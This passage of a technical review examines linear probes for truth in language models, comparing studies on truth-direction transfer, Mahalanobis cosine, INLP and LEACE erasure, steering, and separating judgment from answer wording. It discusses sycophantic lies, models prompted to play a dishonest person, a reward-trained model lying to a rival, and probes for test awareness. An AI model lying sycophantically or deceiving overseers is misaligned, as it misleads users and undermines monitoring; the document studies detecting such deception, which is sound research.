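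Some perturbations may change what a statement claims, although Haller and colleagues describe them as preserving meaning. Changing one digit in "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" makes the statement false, but it still carries the label "true". Typos in a rare name can make it impossible to tell which person or town the statement is about. Wrong labels limit the score any probe can reach. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a probe that ranks the actual truth perfectly will have an AUROC of 0.90. Nobody has counted how many of the perturbed statements became unclear or mislabeled, so it is unknown how much of the decline comes from the model. The concern is strongest for heavy typos and hardly applies to stray punctuation, which leaves every letter in place.

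Automatic negation carries a similar risk, since the library has to find the right verb and the label has to flip. On True-False, negation changed neither the perplexity nor the AUROC of the two activation probes, so it can't have made many labels wrong there. Probes fitted on negated statements work well on negated statements, so the activations separate true from false under negation, and the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found came from probes that had learned the wrong direction. The two-direction model predicts this, because true and false negated statements differ along $t_G - t_P$, which a new probe can learn.

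Perplexity is also only a proxy for distance from the training data. Haller and colleagues checked it against OLMo, a family of models with public training data, by counting how often six-token sequences from each version of True-False occur in that data. The counts correlated with perplexity at −0.69, a fair match across a small number of versions. Translation barely changed the perplexity, yet it lowered the AUROC more than other perturbations did for a similar change in perplexity. Some of that loss may come from translation errors. Bürger and colleagues had a native speaker check their German sentences, and found that a classifier trained only on English lost just a few percentage points on them.

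The results of Poulis and colleagues raise a further doubt about the choice of layer. For each dataset, Haller and colleagues picked the best of a few layers on the original text and used the same layer for the perturbed text. If a model needs more layers to recognize a misspelled word or interpret an unusual word order, the truth of the statement may become separable later than it does for clean text. A probe at the original layer would then show a decline that a probe a few layers later would not. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain everything, because their prompted method, which does not depend on it, also declined on True-False, with a slope of −0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. This result does not show whether the model has lost the fact or can no longer interpret the sentence. To separate the two, one could ask the model to restore each perturbed statement to clean text, and then refit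 the probes on only the statements it restores correctly.

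## Truth directions trained on one kind of truth and tested on another

A truth direction may be applied to statements that are true in a different way from those it was trained on. For example, "a triangle has three sides" is true by definition, while "Peter Pan can fly" is true only within a story. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of truth and tested each probe on all the others. They argue that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work for all kinds of truth to those that work for only one. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had earlier concluded that each task has its own truth direction, which fails to transfer to other tasks.

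### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides and three angles. | A triangle has four sides and four angles. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
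| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information": This is not wrong. | The same action: This is wrong. |

Ying and colleagues had the language model Gemini-3-Pro write the true statements for the first four kinds and then falsify each one by negating it, changing a quantity or swapping in wrong information. That gave about 1,200 statements per kind. They took 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset.

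They also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic set, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model switches from its original answer to the user's. The matching honest reply has the same question and biography, but the user favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate lies from honest replies by detecting agreement, as it could in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data.

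In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement is then what the user expects, and a true statement counts as the lie.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes were logistic regressions on layer 33 activations, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Ying and colleagues chose this setup because it transferred well among the five kinds of truth, so the scores within that group are slightly inflated.

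| Probe fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Each domain | the same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five kinds of truth | either set of lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | the five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | each domain | about equal to the best single-domain probe |

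The probes may transfer well among the five kinds partly because of how the statements were made. The prompt for empirical statements asked for basic, widely known facts, and the false versions are alterations of familiar sentences. A probe that detects familiar phrasing could do well on several of these sets. Familiar phrasing would help it less on the ethical set, where both possible verdicts are stock phrases, yet the probes transferred there too. The statements are also easy to verify. Poulis and colleagues point out that Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth while keeping the difficulty similar. In Poulis and colleagues' own counting experiments, making the same kind of task harder was enough to make the probes fail.

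The two failures have different explanations. A sycophantic reply has the form "I believe the best answer is (D)", so whether it is true depends on the text of option D earlier in the prompt. In the other sets, the reply contains the whole claim or a verdict in words. The score of 0.55 may therefore reflect a change of format as well as a new kind of lie.

On the expectation-inverted set, a direction that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, because the labels are reversed. A score near 0.55 means that the fitted directions stop tracking literal truth once the model is told to play a dishonest person. The probe fitted on this set scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is 0.72 with the sign reversed, so it did pick up some literal truth. The jointly trained probe has to rank true statements as honest in one set and as lies in the other, so it can't simply be detecting truth.

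### Why transfer scores do not settle the matter

Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer between two domains, since the probe may have learned a different one. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. In domain A, true statements sit at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). In domain B, the first coordinate is still 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the second varies at random with a standard deviation of 3. The difference of means in A points along (1, 3). In B, the average scores of true and false statements along this direction differ by only 2, while the standard deviation within each class is 9, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56. The direction (1, 0) scores every true statement above every false one in both domains, and a probe fitted on both would learn a direction close to it.

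Success after joint training is just as ambiguous. Suppose instead that true and false statements have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in domain A, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in domain B. A probe fitted on A gives every statement in B a score of zero, for an AUROC of 0.5. A probe fitted on both domains can use the direction (1, 1) to separate true from false in each. This direction is the sum of two unrelated features, and the model has no feature for truth in general.

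Both models would produce the pattern in the table, with poor transfer and a successful joint probe. Testing the probe on a domain left out of its training mix can help tell them apart. A general feature should still work there, while a sum of separate features should not, because it lacks the feature for that domain. Ying and colleagues' joint probe had seen examples from every domain it was tested on, so its success shows only that one linear readout can work for all of them.

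### The case for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues left tasks out of training. They used seven datasets: two of general questions, two of reading comprehension, one of biology questions and two of mathematics problems. Their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, rather than whether a statement it read was true. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and two other models gave similar results.

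Probes transferred among the tasks that rely on recalling general facts but mostly failed between those tasks and biology or mathematics. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially whichever task they held out. A neural network with 16 expert modules did no better than a linear probe on the same six tasks. Even the weighted sum of the six probes that best fit labelled data from the seventh task did worse than a probe trained directly on that task.

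These results are the best evidence against a general truth direction, but six tasks may be too few to find one. If each probe combines a shared direction with a task-specific part, a weighted sum of six probes reduces the task-specific parts without removing them. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who trained on more than 40 datasets and got robust transfer across tasks.

Some other arguments for separate directions are weaker. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. They reason that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. But adding seven copies of the same direction gives that direction again, so the result is also compatible with a shared direction.

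They also trained sparse probes, which use only a few coordinates, and found that most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their coordinates. But the residual stream has no preferred coordinate axes, and when several coordinates carry similar information, a sparse probe may pick different ones for different datasets.

The main geometric evidence that the probes are "orthogonal" is their low cosine similarity, which was below 0.5 for most pairs. That is a loose standard in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. Across pairs of tasks, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, so it accounted for only 35% of the variance in transfer.

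### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Cosine similarity counts every dimension of activation space equally, even those in which activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-70B. Two probes can differ widely in the remaining dimensions and still give nearly the same scores. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data:

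$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

Two probes with weights $u = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the test activations have variance 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them, the numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is 100 − 1 = 99. Each square root in the denominator is $\sqrt{101}$, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. It is high because nearly all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first coordinate, where their weights are equal.

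$\cos_\Sigma(u, v)$ is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because the scores $u^\top h$ and $v^\top h$ have covariance $u^\top \Sigma v$ and variances $u^\top \Sigma u$ and $v^\top \Sigma v$.

For each pair of domains, Ying and colleagues compared the transferred probe with a probe fitted on the test domain. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, including some that transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. Low cosines like those Azizian and colleagues found are therefore poor evidence that two tasks have separate truth directions, although their failed transfers do not depend on the choice of cosine.

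Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later worked out why the prediction is so accurate. Let $s$ be the gap between the transferred probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally large and the scores in each are normally distributed, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

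where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula holds when the comparison probe is close to optimal and separates the classes by a wide margin. Both quantities level off as $s$ grows, at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line with a slope of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ at the centre.

| $s$ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
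| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The expression $s/\sqrt{4 + s^2}$ is also the correlation between a probe's score and the true label when the classes are balanced. If a comparison probe separates the classes widely, its scores are nearly a copy of the labels, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as agreeing with the labels. The high $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence about how models represent truth. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found $R^2$ values between 0.935 and 0.994 across three models, several layers and three subject areas, including gender classification and general text classification. For general text classification, the ordinary cosine had an $R^2$ of only 0.06. The $R^2$ fell to 0.79 when they used difference-of-means directions, which can be far from optimal for classification.

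The measure explains how two probes can work equally well even when their weights look unrelated. It doesn't reduce the labelling needed, because the comparison probe needs labelled examples from the target domain, and anyone who has those can test the first probe on them directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte list this need for labels as a limitation and suggest unsupervised probes as a possible solution.

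### Base models and chat models

Developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model through further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues fitted probes on kinds of truth and tested them on the sycophantic lies in both versions. For both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model, but in the chat models it was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. The pattern was the same for Llama-3B. The probe directions were also more similar to one another in the base models than in the chat models.

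They propose that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood in activation space, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison supports the first claim better than the second. Nobody changed the geometry to test whether sycophancy would change too, and post-training changes much else about a model, so the difference in geometry could be a by-product of whatever makes chat models defer to users.

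The size of the effect also depends on how the probe is fitted. In the two Qwen models, the gap between base and chat appeared only under stronger regularisation, which penalises large probe weights more heavily. The detailed base–chat comparison used that stronger setting for all models, whereas the main transfer table used a much weaker one. This may partly explain why the chat version of Llama-70B scored 0.62 in the comparison and about 0.55 in the table. Even the base models stayed below 0.75, so a probe fitted on factual statements would be an unreliable detector of sycophancy in either version.

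### Removing directions to find others

If several truth directions coexist, a probe fitted in the usual way returns only one of them or a mixture. Removing a direction and fitting again can bring out the rest. The standard method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors:

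1. Fit a linear classifier for the concept and take its weight vector $w$, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: $h \leftarrow h - ww^\top h$.
3. Fit a new classifier on the result. Its direction is perpendicular to all earlier ones.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class.

On word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, so INLP removes only the information that a linear classifier can use.

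INLP can take more rounds than the concept has dimensions, as the two-feature example from the first section shows. The concept $t$ is 1 or −1, an unrelated feature $f$ is 3 or −3, and the activation is $(t + 0.5f,\ f)$. Logistic regression finds $(1, -0.5)$. After that direction is removed, the remaining coordinate is proportional to $0.5t + 1.25f$, which still ranks the classes with an AUROC of 0.75. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes the rest of the activation, even though the concept moves activations along a single line. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection removing the difference between class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, although *Null It Out* had concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

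Ying and colleagues adapted INLP into a two-stage search called stratified INLP. They first ran INLP on data from all domains together, which yielded mutually perpendicular directions that each predicted truth across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on reports of insider trading. After removing these directions, along with others that only some domains shared, they ran INLP on each domain separately. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

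The first stage isolates directions that can be read as truth in every domain, but it has the same weakness as any joint probe. Given the two unrelated features above, it would return $(1, 1)$ as a general direction. The second stage isolates whatever still predicts the label in one domain after the shared directions are removed. This may be a domain-specific representation of truth or a shortcut specific to one dataset, since either would give high accuracy in that domain and chance performance elsewhere. Bürger and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they removed their two truth directions and found another direction that worked only for cities.

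To look for directions between the two extremes, Ying and colleagues used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess, by any convex measure of loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, projects out the difference between the classes, and reverses the rescaling. For two classes with mean difference $\delta$, overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

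$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

In the two-feature example, the fraction works out to a multiple of $t$, and LEACE turns $(t + 0.5f,\ f)$ into $(0.5f,\ f)$, which removes the concept and leaves the other feature intact. Projecting out the mean difference directly would give $(0,\ f)$, which also removes the $0.5f$ from the first coordinate.

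*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose nine positive examples score 1 and one scores −9, while nine negative examples score −1 and one scores 9. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.81. Ying and colleagues measured the AUROC after erasure, and it did fall to about 0.5 in the erased domain.

They erased the truth signal for one domain of statements at a time and refitted all the probes. Probes for the other domains remained accurate on their own domains, so those domains must contain a usable signal that the erased domain doesn't share. This holds even for pairs of domains between which probes had transferred almost perfectly. Transfer between the remaining domains survived in some cases and collapsed in others, depending on which domain's signal had been erased. This suggests that some directions are shared by several domains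 but not all.

Ying and colleagues also fitted a model of shared subspaces to these scores, and it assigned most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. They call this a mathematical validation of their hypothesis, but the model allows a separate subspace for every combination of domains and could fit many uneven patterns, so it is better seen as a compact description of the scores.

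### Directions that predict truth but do not steer

Steering could show which of these directions the model uses. Ying and colleagues applied stratified INLP to Llama-8B and obtained one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. Then they added each direction to the output of the MLP at layer 15 and measured the change in

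$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

Most domain-specific directions moved this difference the intended way, by 0.05 on average, which raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction moved it by −0.07, which lowered those odds by about 7%. Effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer and close to zero where it preferred the wrong one. The domain-specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised that of the wrong one more.

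These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues report no results for random directions as a comparison. The test also favours the domain-specific directions, because the questions are factual and many of those directions came from factual datasets. The domain-specific direction for sycophancy did more harm than the general one, so a direction's source seems to matter at least as much as its generality.

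Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction exists only as a sum of specific ones. On this reading, the probe adds up separate features, and the model's later layers never use the sum itself. The harm done by the sycophancy direction fits this reading, because a sum that contains that direction would have some of the same effect. The failures on left-out tasks that Azizian and colleagues found fit it too. The general direction could still be useful for monitoring, but only for kinds of falsehood that resemble those in its training data.

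The other reading is that the model does represent truth in general, but the experiment failed to engage that representation. Later layers might use a general truth feature when judging a claim but not when recalling a name. The experiment may also have added the wrong vector, since INLP returns classifier weights, which need not match the concept's direction. In the two-feature example, adding the logistic regression direction $(1, -0.5)$ raises $t$ by 1.25 but also lowers $f$ by 0.5. This side effect could be worse for a general probe than for a specific one, because a general probe has to cancel differences between many domains. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions influence outputs more than classifier weights do, which is consistent with this explanation.

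The evidence slightly favors a sum of specific features, but a single steering experiment with effects of 5 to 7% is not enough to establish how the model works. A stronger test would fit the general direction as a difference of means with one domain held out. It would then steer the model on that domain, in a task where the model has to judge claims, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. Steering should shift the model's judgments if the direction is a general truth feature, and have little effect if it is a sum of specific features.

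## Separating a model's judgment from the answer format

When a model answers "Is the proposed answer correct?" with "Yes" or "No", its judgment matches its next word. A probe fitted on activations just before the model replies may detect that the model judges the proposed answer correct, that it is about to write "Yes", or a mixture of the two. More examples in the same format don't help distinguish these possibilities. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases where two candidate labels agree on every fitting example.

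Jayabahu studied the consequences in a game where the prompt tells the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted to those trials could be tracking either one. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. The code letters for the answers changed on every trial so that the probe couldn't just track a letter. In a copy of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward to play the game, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC on rival trials of 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 for the true bit. This shows that the bit was still readable, although the probe may have read it from a retained copy of the prompt.

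Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled examples from the context where the two labels differ. Jang and colleagues tried to separate the model's judgment from its answer without such labels.

### Pairs that differ only in the instruction

Jang and colleagues use "judgment" for a model's internal assessment and "verdict" for the response it writes. In their main experiments, four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics, science, general exam and trivia questions from four datasets. Each model was then shown its own answer and asked whether that answer was correct. The main results cover fourteen of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, because the other two had too few wrong answers.

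Under the Yes/No instruction, they fitted a difference-of-means probe $w$ to the last layer's activations just before the verdict, using labels from the benchmarks' answer keys. They then applied this fixed probe to unseen questions under other instructions.

To estimate the effect of the instruction, Jang and colleagues had the model judge the same answers in five formats: Yes/No, True/False, A/B, B/A (where B means correct) and a full sentence. They computed the difference between the activations for every pair of formats. They added differences between an affirmative and a negated question from two other tasks, which asked whether one statement follows from another and whether a response is safe. They then centred the differences and applied SVD as described earlier. The leading directions, the columns of $E$, span what they call the expression subspace, and the corrected probe is $(I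 - EE^\top)w$.

Centring removes any shift that is the same for all inputs, which could not change the AUROC anyway, and keeps the part of the difference that varies between inputs. In the coordinates of the earlier negation example, a correct answer has the activation (1, 2) under the affirmative question and (1, −2) under the negated one, while an incorrect answer has (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). The differences are (0, 4) and (0, −4), so $E$ has the single column (0, 1), and

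$$(I - EE^\top)\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The resulting direction ranks correct answers above incorrect ones under both questions. Estimating $E$ required no labels, because each input is compared with itself.

Jang and colleagues chose the number of directions by split-half stability. They kept the largest number for which every principal angle between the subspaces from the two halves of the data had a cosine of at least 0.95 (an angle of at most about 18 degrees). The format pairs alone gave about six dimensions and the negation pairs alone about three, compared with a median of eight for both together.

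This rule guards against results that depend on which questions happened to be chosen, but not against results that depend on how the instructions are worded. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Two directions built from the same prompt wording and disjoint halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.3749.

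Jang and colleagues therefore tested new wordings separately, estimating the subspace on three wordings of the instructions and applying it to two others. Under the negated question, the median AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.788, compared with 0.811 for a subspace estimated on the wording being tested. With five new, unrelated wordings, the mean AUROC rose from 0.652 to 0.792, and a target-fitted probe reached 0.804. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording.

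### Answer symbols and answer meanings

Four conditions were not used to estimate the subspace for correctness: the negated question "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" and three formats in which "No", "False" or "0" means correct. The table gives mean AUROCs against the benchmark labels. The verdict column gives the mean AUROC for the model's own preference between the two possible answers.

| Instruction | Verdict | Original probe | Corrected probe | Target-fitted probe |
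|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| A/B | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.804 |
| B/A | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.805 | 0.801 |
| 1/0 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.814 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |

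With letters or digits as answers, the original probe scores within 0.01 of the target-fitted one. Its score drops by about 0.14 to 0.17 when the model must express a positive judgment with "No" or "False". Reversing the mapping does not explain this drop by itself, because switching from A/B to B/A has little effect. The original probe probably captures the model's inclination to affirm as well as its judgment.

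The original probe's score can fall further in individual cases than the averages show. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, negation lowered it from 0.859 to 0.174, although the accuracy of the model's verdicts stayed at 0.853. The corrected probe scored 0.829. For Qwen2.5-7B on exam questions, the original probe stayed at 0.733 while the verdicts fell to 0.351.

Aliasing accounts for both cases. When a model handles the negation correctly, it switches its answer word, and a probe that relies on that word switches its prediction too. If the model ignores the negation, it keeps the same word, so the probe still works but the model's answer is wrong. Across the fourteen combinations, the probe's loss under negation tended to be larger where the model gave the right word more often (rank correlation of 0.62).

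The correction also worked on the other two tasks, for which Jang and colleagues took the negation pairs from the correctness task and held out each task's own negated question. On entailment (whether one statement follows from another), it raised the AUROC under negation from 0.504 to 0.827, the same as the target-fitted probe. On safety, the AUROC rose from 0.480 to 0.891, compared with 0.881 for the target-fitted probe.

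They fixed the method and wrote down their predictions before running a fifth model, Gemma-2-9B. Its original probe scored 0.545 under the negated question and 0.630 when "No" meant correct. The corrected probe scored 0.798 and 0.802, slightly above the target-fitted probes. Two of the four datasets had fewer than 100 wrong answers for this model, so these averages are less certain than those in the table. In later tests on other models, the size of the problem varied widely. The original probe lost 0.38 under negation in Qwen2.5-32B but at most 0.03 in OLMo-2-7B, so there was almost nothing to correct in OLMo-2-7B.

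The damage appears late in the network. Halfway through the layers, the original probe scored 0.786 under Yes/No and 0.783 under the negated question. At nine tenths of the depth, it scored 0.813 and 0.632. A probe that only needs to survive a change of instruction could therefore read the middle layers without correction, and would score about 0.02 lower than the corrected probe at the last layer.

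Poulis and colleagues found the reverse order for negated statements, where probe predictions were inverted in early layers and recovered later. The two results are compatible because the negations have different effects. The model has to process a "not" inside a statement before truth becomes readable, since it affects what is true. A "not" in the question instead affects which word expresses the judgment, and the model seems to prepare that word late.

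### What the subspace removes

The data used for the estimate did not include the negated correctness question, but they did include negation pairs from entailment and safety. Jang and colleagues measured how much each kind of pair contributed. Under the negated question, the corrected probe reached 0.733 with format pairs alone, 0.801 with negation pairs alone, and 0.802 with both. Format pairs alone thus produce little more than half of the gain, and they add almost nothing when combined with negation pairs.

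The formats in which "No" or "False" means correct are a harder test, since neither word had that meaning in any pair used to estimate the subspace. Negation pairs alone raised the AUROC from 0.640 to 0.777 when "No" meant correct. The subspace therefore captures something that negated questions and reversed answer words have in common. It is unclear whether it would help with a different kind of instruction, such as a request for an open-ended critique.

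About half of the original probe's squared length lies in the expression subspace, but removing that half did not change the probe's score under Yes/No. This is expected under aliasing, because information about the upcoming word mostly duplicates information about the judgment in the Yes/No format. A probe can therefore lose the word information and still rank the answers equally well.

The controls rule out some other explanations, though not equally well:

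- **Random directions.** Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing, as expected of such a weak control.
- **Leading directions of variance.** Removing the same number of principal components lowered the median AUROC under negation by 0.087, whereas removing the expression subspace raised it by 0.093. But those components contain nearly 99% of the probe's squared length, so little of the probe was left to test. A fairer control would remove a comparable half of the probe along directions unrelated to the answer word.
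- **Directions that identify the instruction.** Erasing them with LEACE or INLP left the median under negation at about 0.69, while the corrected probe reached 0.805. These methods target information that tells the instructions apart, and a difference between their averages does not disturb the ranking within one instruction. In the negation example, the two questions have the same average activation, so LEACE would find nothing to erase.

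Jang and colleagues also checked whether the subspace came from inputs where the new instruction changed the model's judgment. They re-estimated it using only pairs where the model's two verdicts expressed the same judgment. The median under negation was 0.784, slightly below the usual 0.805, so changes of judgment can explain at most a small part of the gain.

### Steering along the original direction

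There is some evidence that the original probe detects the process of judging, because the activations become more informative once the model has been asked to judge. A probe scored 0.741 at the last token of the proposed answer, before the model had read any question about correctness. A newly fitted probe scored 0.812 after the question.

Jang and colleagues then added the probe's direction to activations at three quarters of the model's depth, in units of one standard deviation of the activations along that direction. Each unit shifted the model's preference for the answer meaning "correct" by 2.39 logits in the Yes/No format, 1.30 with the letters A/B and 0.46 with B/A. Control directions had almost no effect in any of the three formats. The effect on actual verdicts was modest. Going from one unit below the normal activation to one unit above it raised the share of "correct" verdicts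 by 9.3 percentage points for Yes/No, 4.3 for A/B and 2.7 for B/A.

The effect is larger under A/B than under B/A, which suggests that the direction also promotes the letter A. If the letter effect adds to the judgment effect under A/B and subtracts from it under B/A, the judgment accounts for (1.30 + 0.46)/2 = 0.88 logits and the letter for (1.30 − 0.46)/2 = 0.42. At nine tenths of the depth, the effect under B/A was −0.16, so steering there pushed the model towards the answer meaning "incorrect".

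These interventions used the original direction, which still includes the part inside the expression subspace, and only under the three formats above. They show that the original direction influences verdicts, but the corrected direction remains untested. A more informative experiment would add the corrected direction to the model's activations under the negated question. Pushing towards "correct" should make "No" more likely if the direction carries the judgment, but "Yes" more likely if it carries an inclination to affirm. Jang and colleagues name targeted interventions on judgment and expression as a next step.

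### Whether the probe tracks the model's own judgment

Benchmark labels record whether an answer is correct, which the model may misjudge. If a model misjudges 20% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones, a probe that recovers its yes-or-no judgments perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.80 against the benchmark labels. We therefore cannot determine from the corrected probe's AUROC of 0.802 how completely it recovers the model's judgment.

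Probes fitted on correctness labels may follow the model's opinion rather than correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where four models confidently rejected their own correct answers or endorsed their own wrong ones. In all eight tests of transfer between mathematics and questions about film casts, a difference-of-means direction fitted only on correctness labels tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones. Lu selected these conflicts on purpose, so the results don't show how common they are. The finding is partly good news for Jang and colleagues because it suggests that benchmark labels can lead to a probe for the model's judgment, but it also means that the benchmark is a poor standard for scoring such a probe.

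Jang and colleagues also fitted the probe to the model's own Yes/No verdicts instead of benchmark labels. This makes the aliasing complete, because the label is the answer word itself. Scored against those verdicts, the probe's median AUROC fell from 0.996 under Yes/No to 0.354 under the negated question. Removing the expression subspace raised it to 0.925. This is better evidence than the benchmark scores that the corrected probe recovers the model's own assessment.

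They also look at inputs for which the model's verdicts under the two questions contradict each other. On these, the corrected probe still predicted the Yes/No verdict with a median AUROC of 0.953. They conclude that the judgment stayed the same and only its expression changed. But a model whose verdicts contradict each other has given the same answer to both questions, such as "Yes" to both "correct?" and "incorrect?", so a probe that tracked only the answer word would also do well on these inputs.

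Inputs with consistent verdicts are more informative because the answer word changes while the judgment does not. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave consistent verdicts on 79% of inputs. Removing the subspace raised the AUROC over all inputs from 0.085 to 0.933, which a probe for the answer word could not have achieved.

A direction can also stay the same across formats and still represent something broader than a judgment of correctness. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, took the first principal component of Qwen2.5-14B's activations while it judged 175 statements about values, once by choosing support or oppose and once by giving a rating from 0 to 9. The two directions were most alike at layer 28, with a correlation of 0.761. Scores along this axis also had a correlation of 0.995 with scores along a direction for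 true and false statements about alphabetical order. The axis thus mixes what the model approves of with what it accepts as true. In all three of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the positive class is the favourable one (correct, entailed or safe), so their results would look much the same if the corrected probe tracked general approval.

### Contrast-consistent search and the most prominent feature

Jang and colleagues estimate the expression subspace without benchmark labels, but their main probe still needs them. They compared the corrected probe with a supervised baseline, a difference of means fitted on labelled activations from both A/B and B/A. Under the negated question, the baseline scored 0.794 and the corrected probe 0.802. When "No" meant correct, they scored 0.789 and 0.781. Jang and colleagues accept that the two perform about equally well and present the smaller need for labels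 as the corrected probe's advantage. The saving is slight in their setting because whether an answer is correct does not depend on the response format, so anyone with Yes/No labels can reuse them after running the model again in another format. The subspace would be more useful to someone who has a fitted probe but no longer has its labelled data.

Earlier researchers had tried to find the truth direction itself without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each question, they gave the model one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". They subtracted the average activation of each group, to remove the effect of the final word, and trained a linear probe to assign each text a probability $p$ of being true. The training loss for a pair is

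$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

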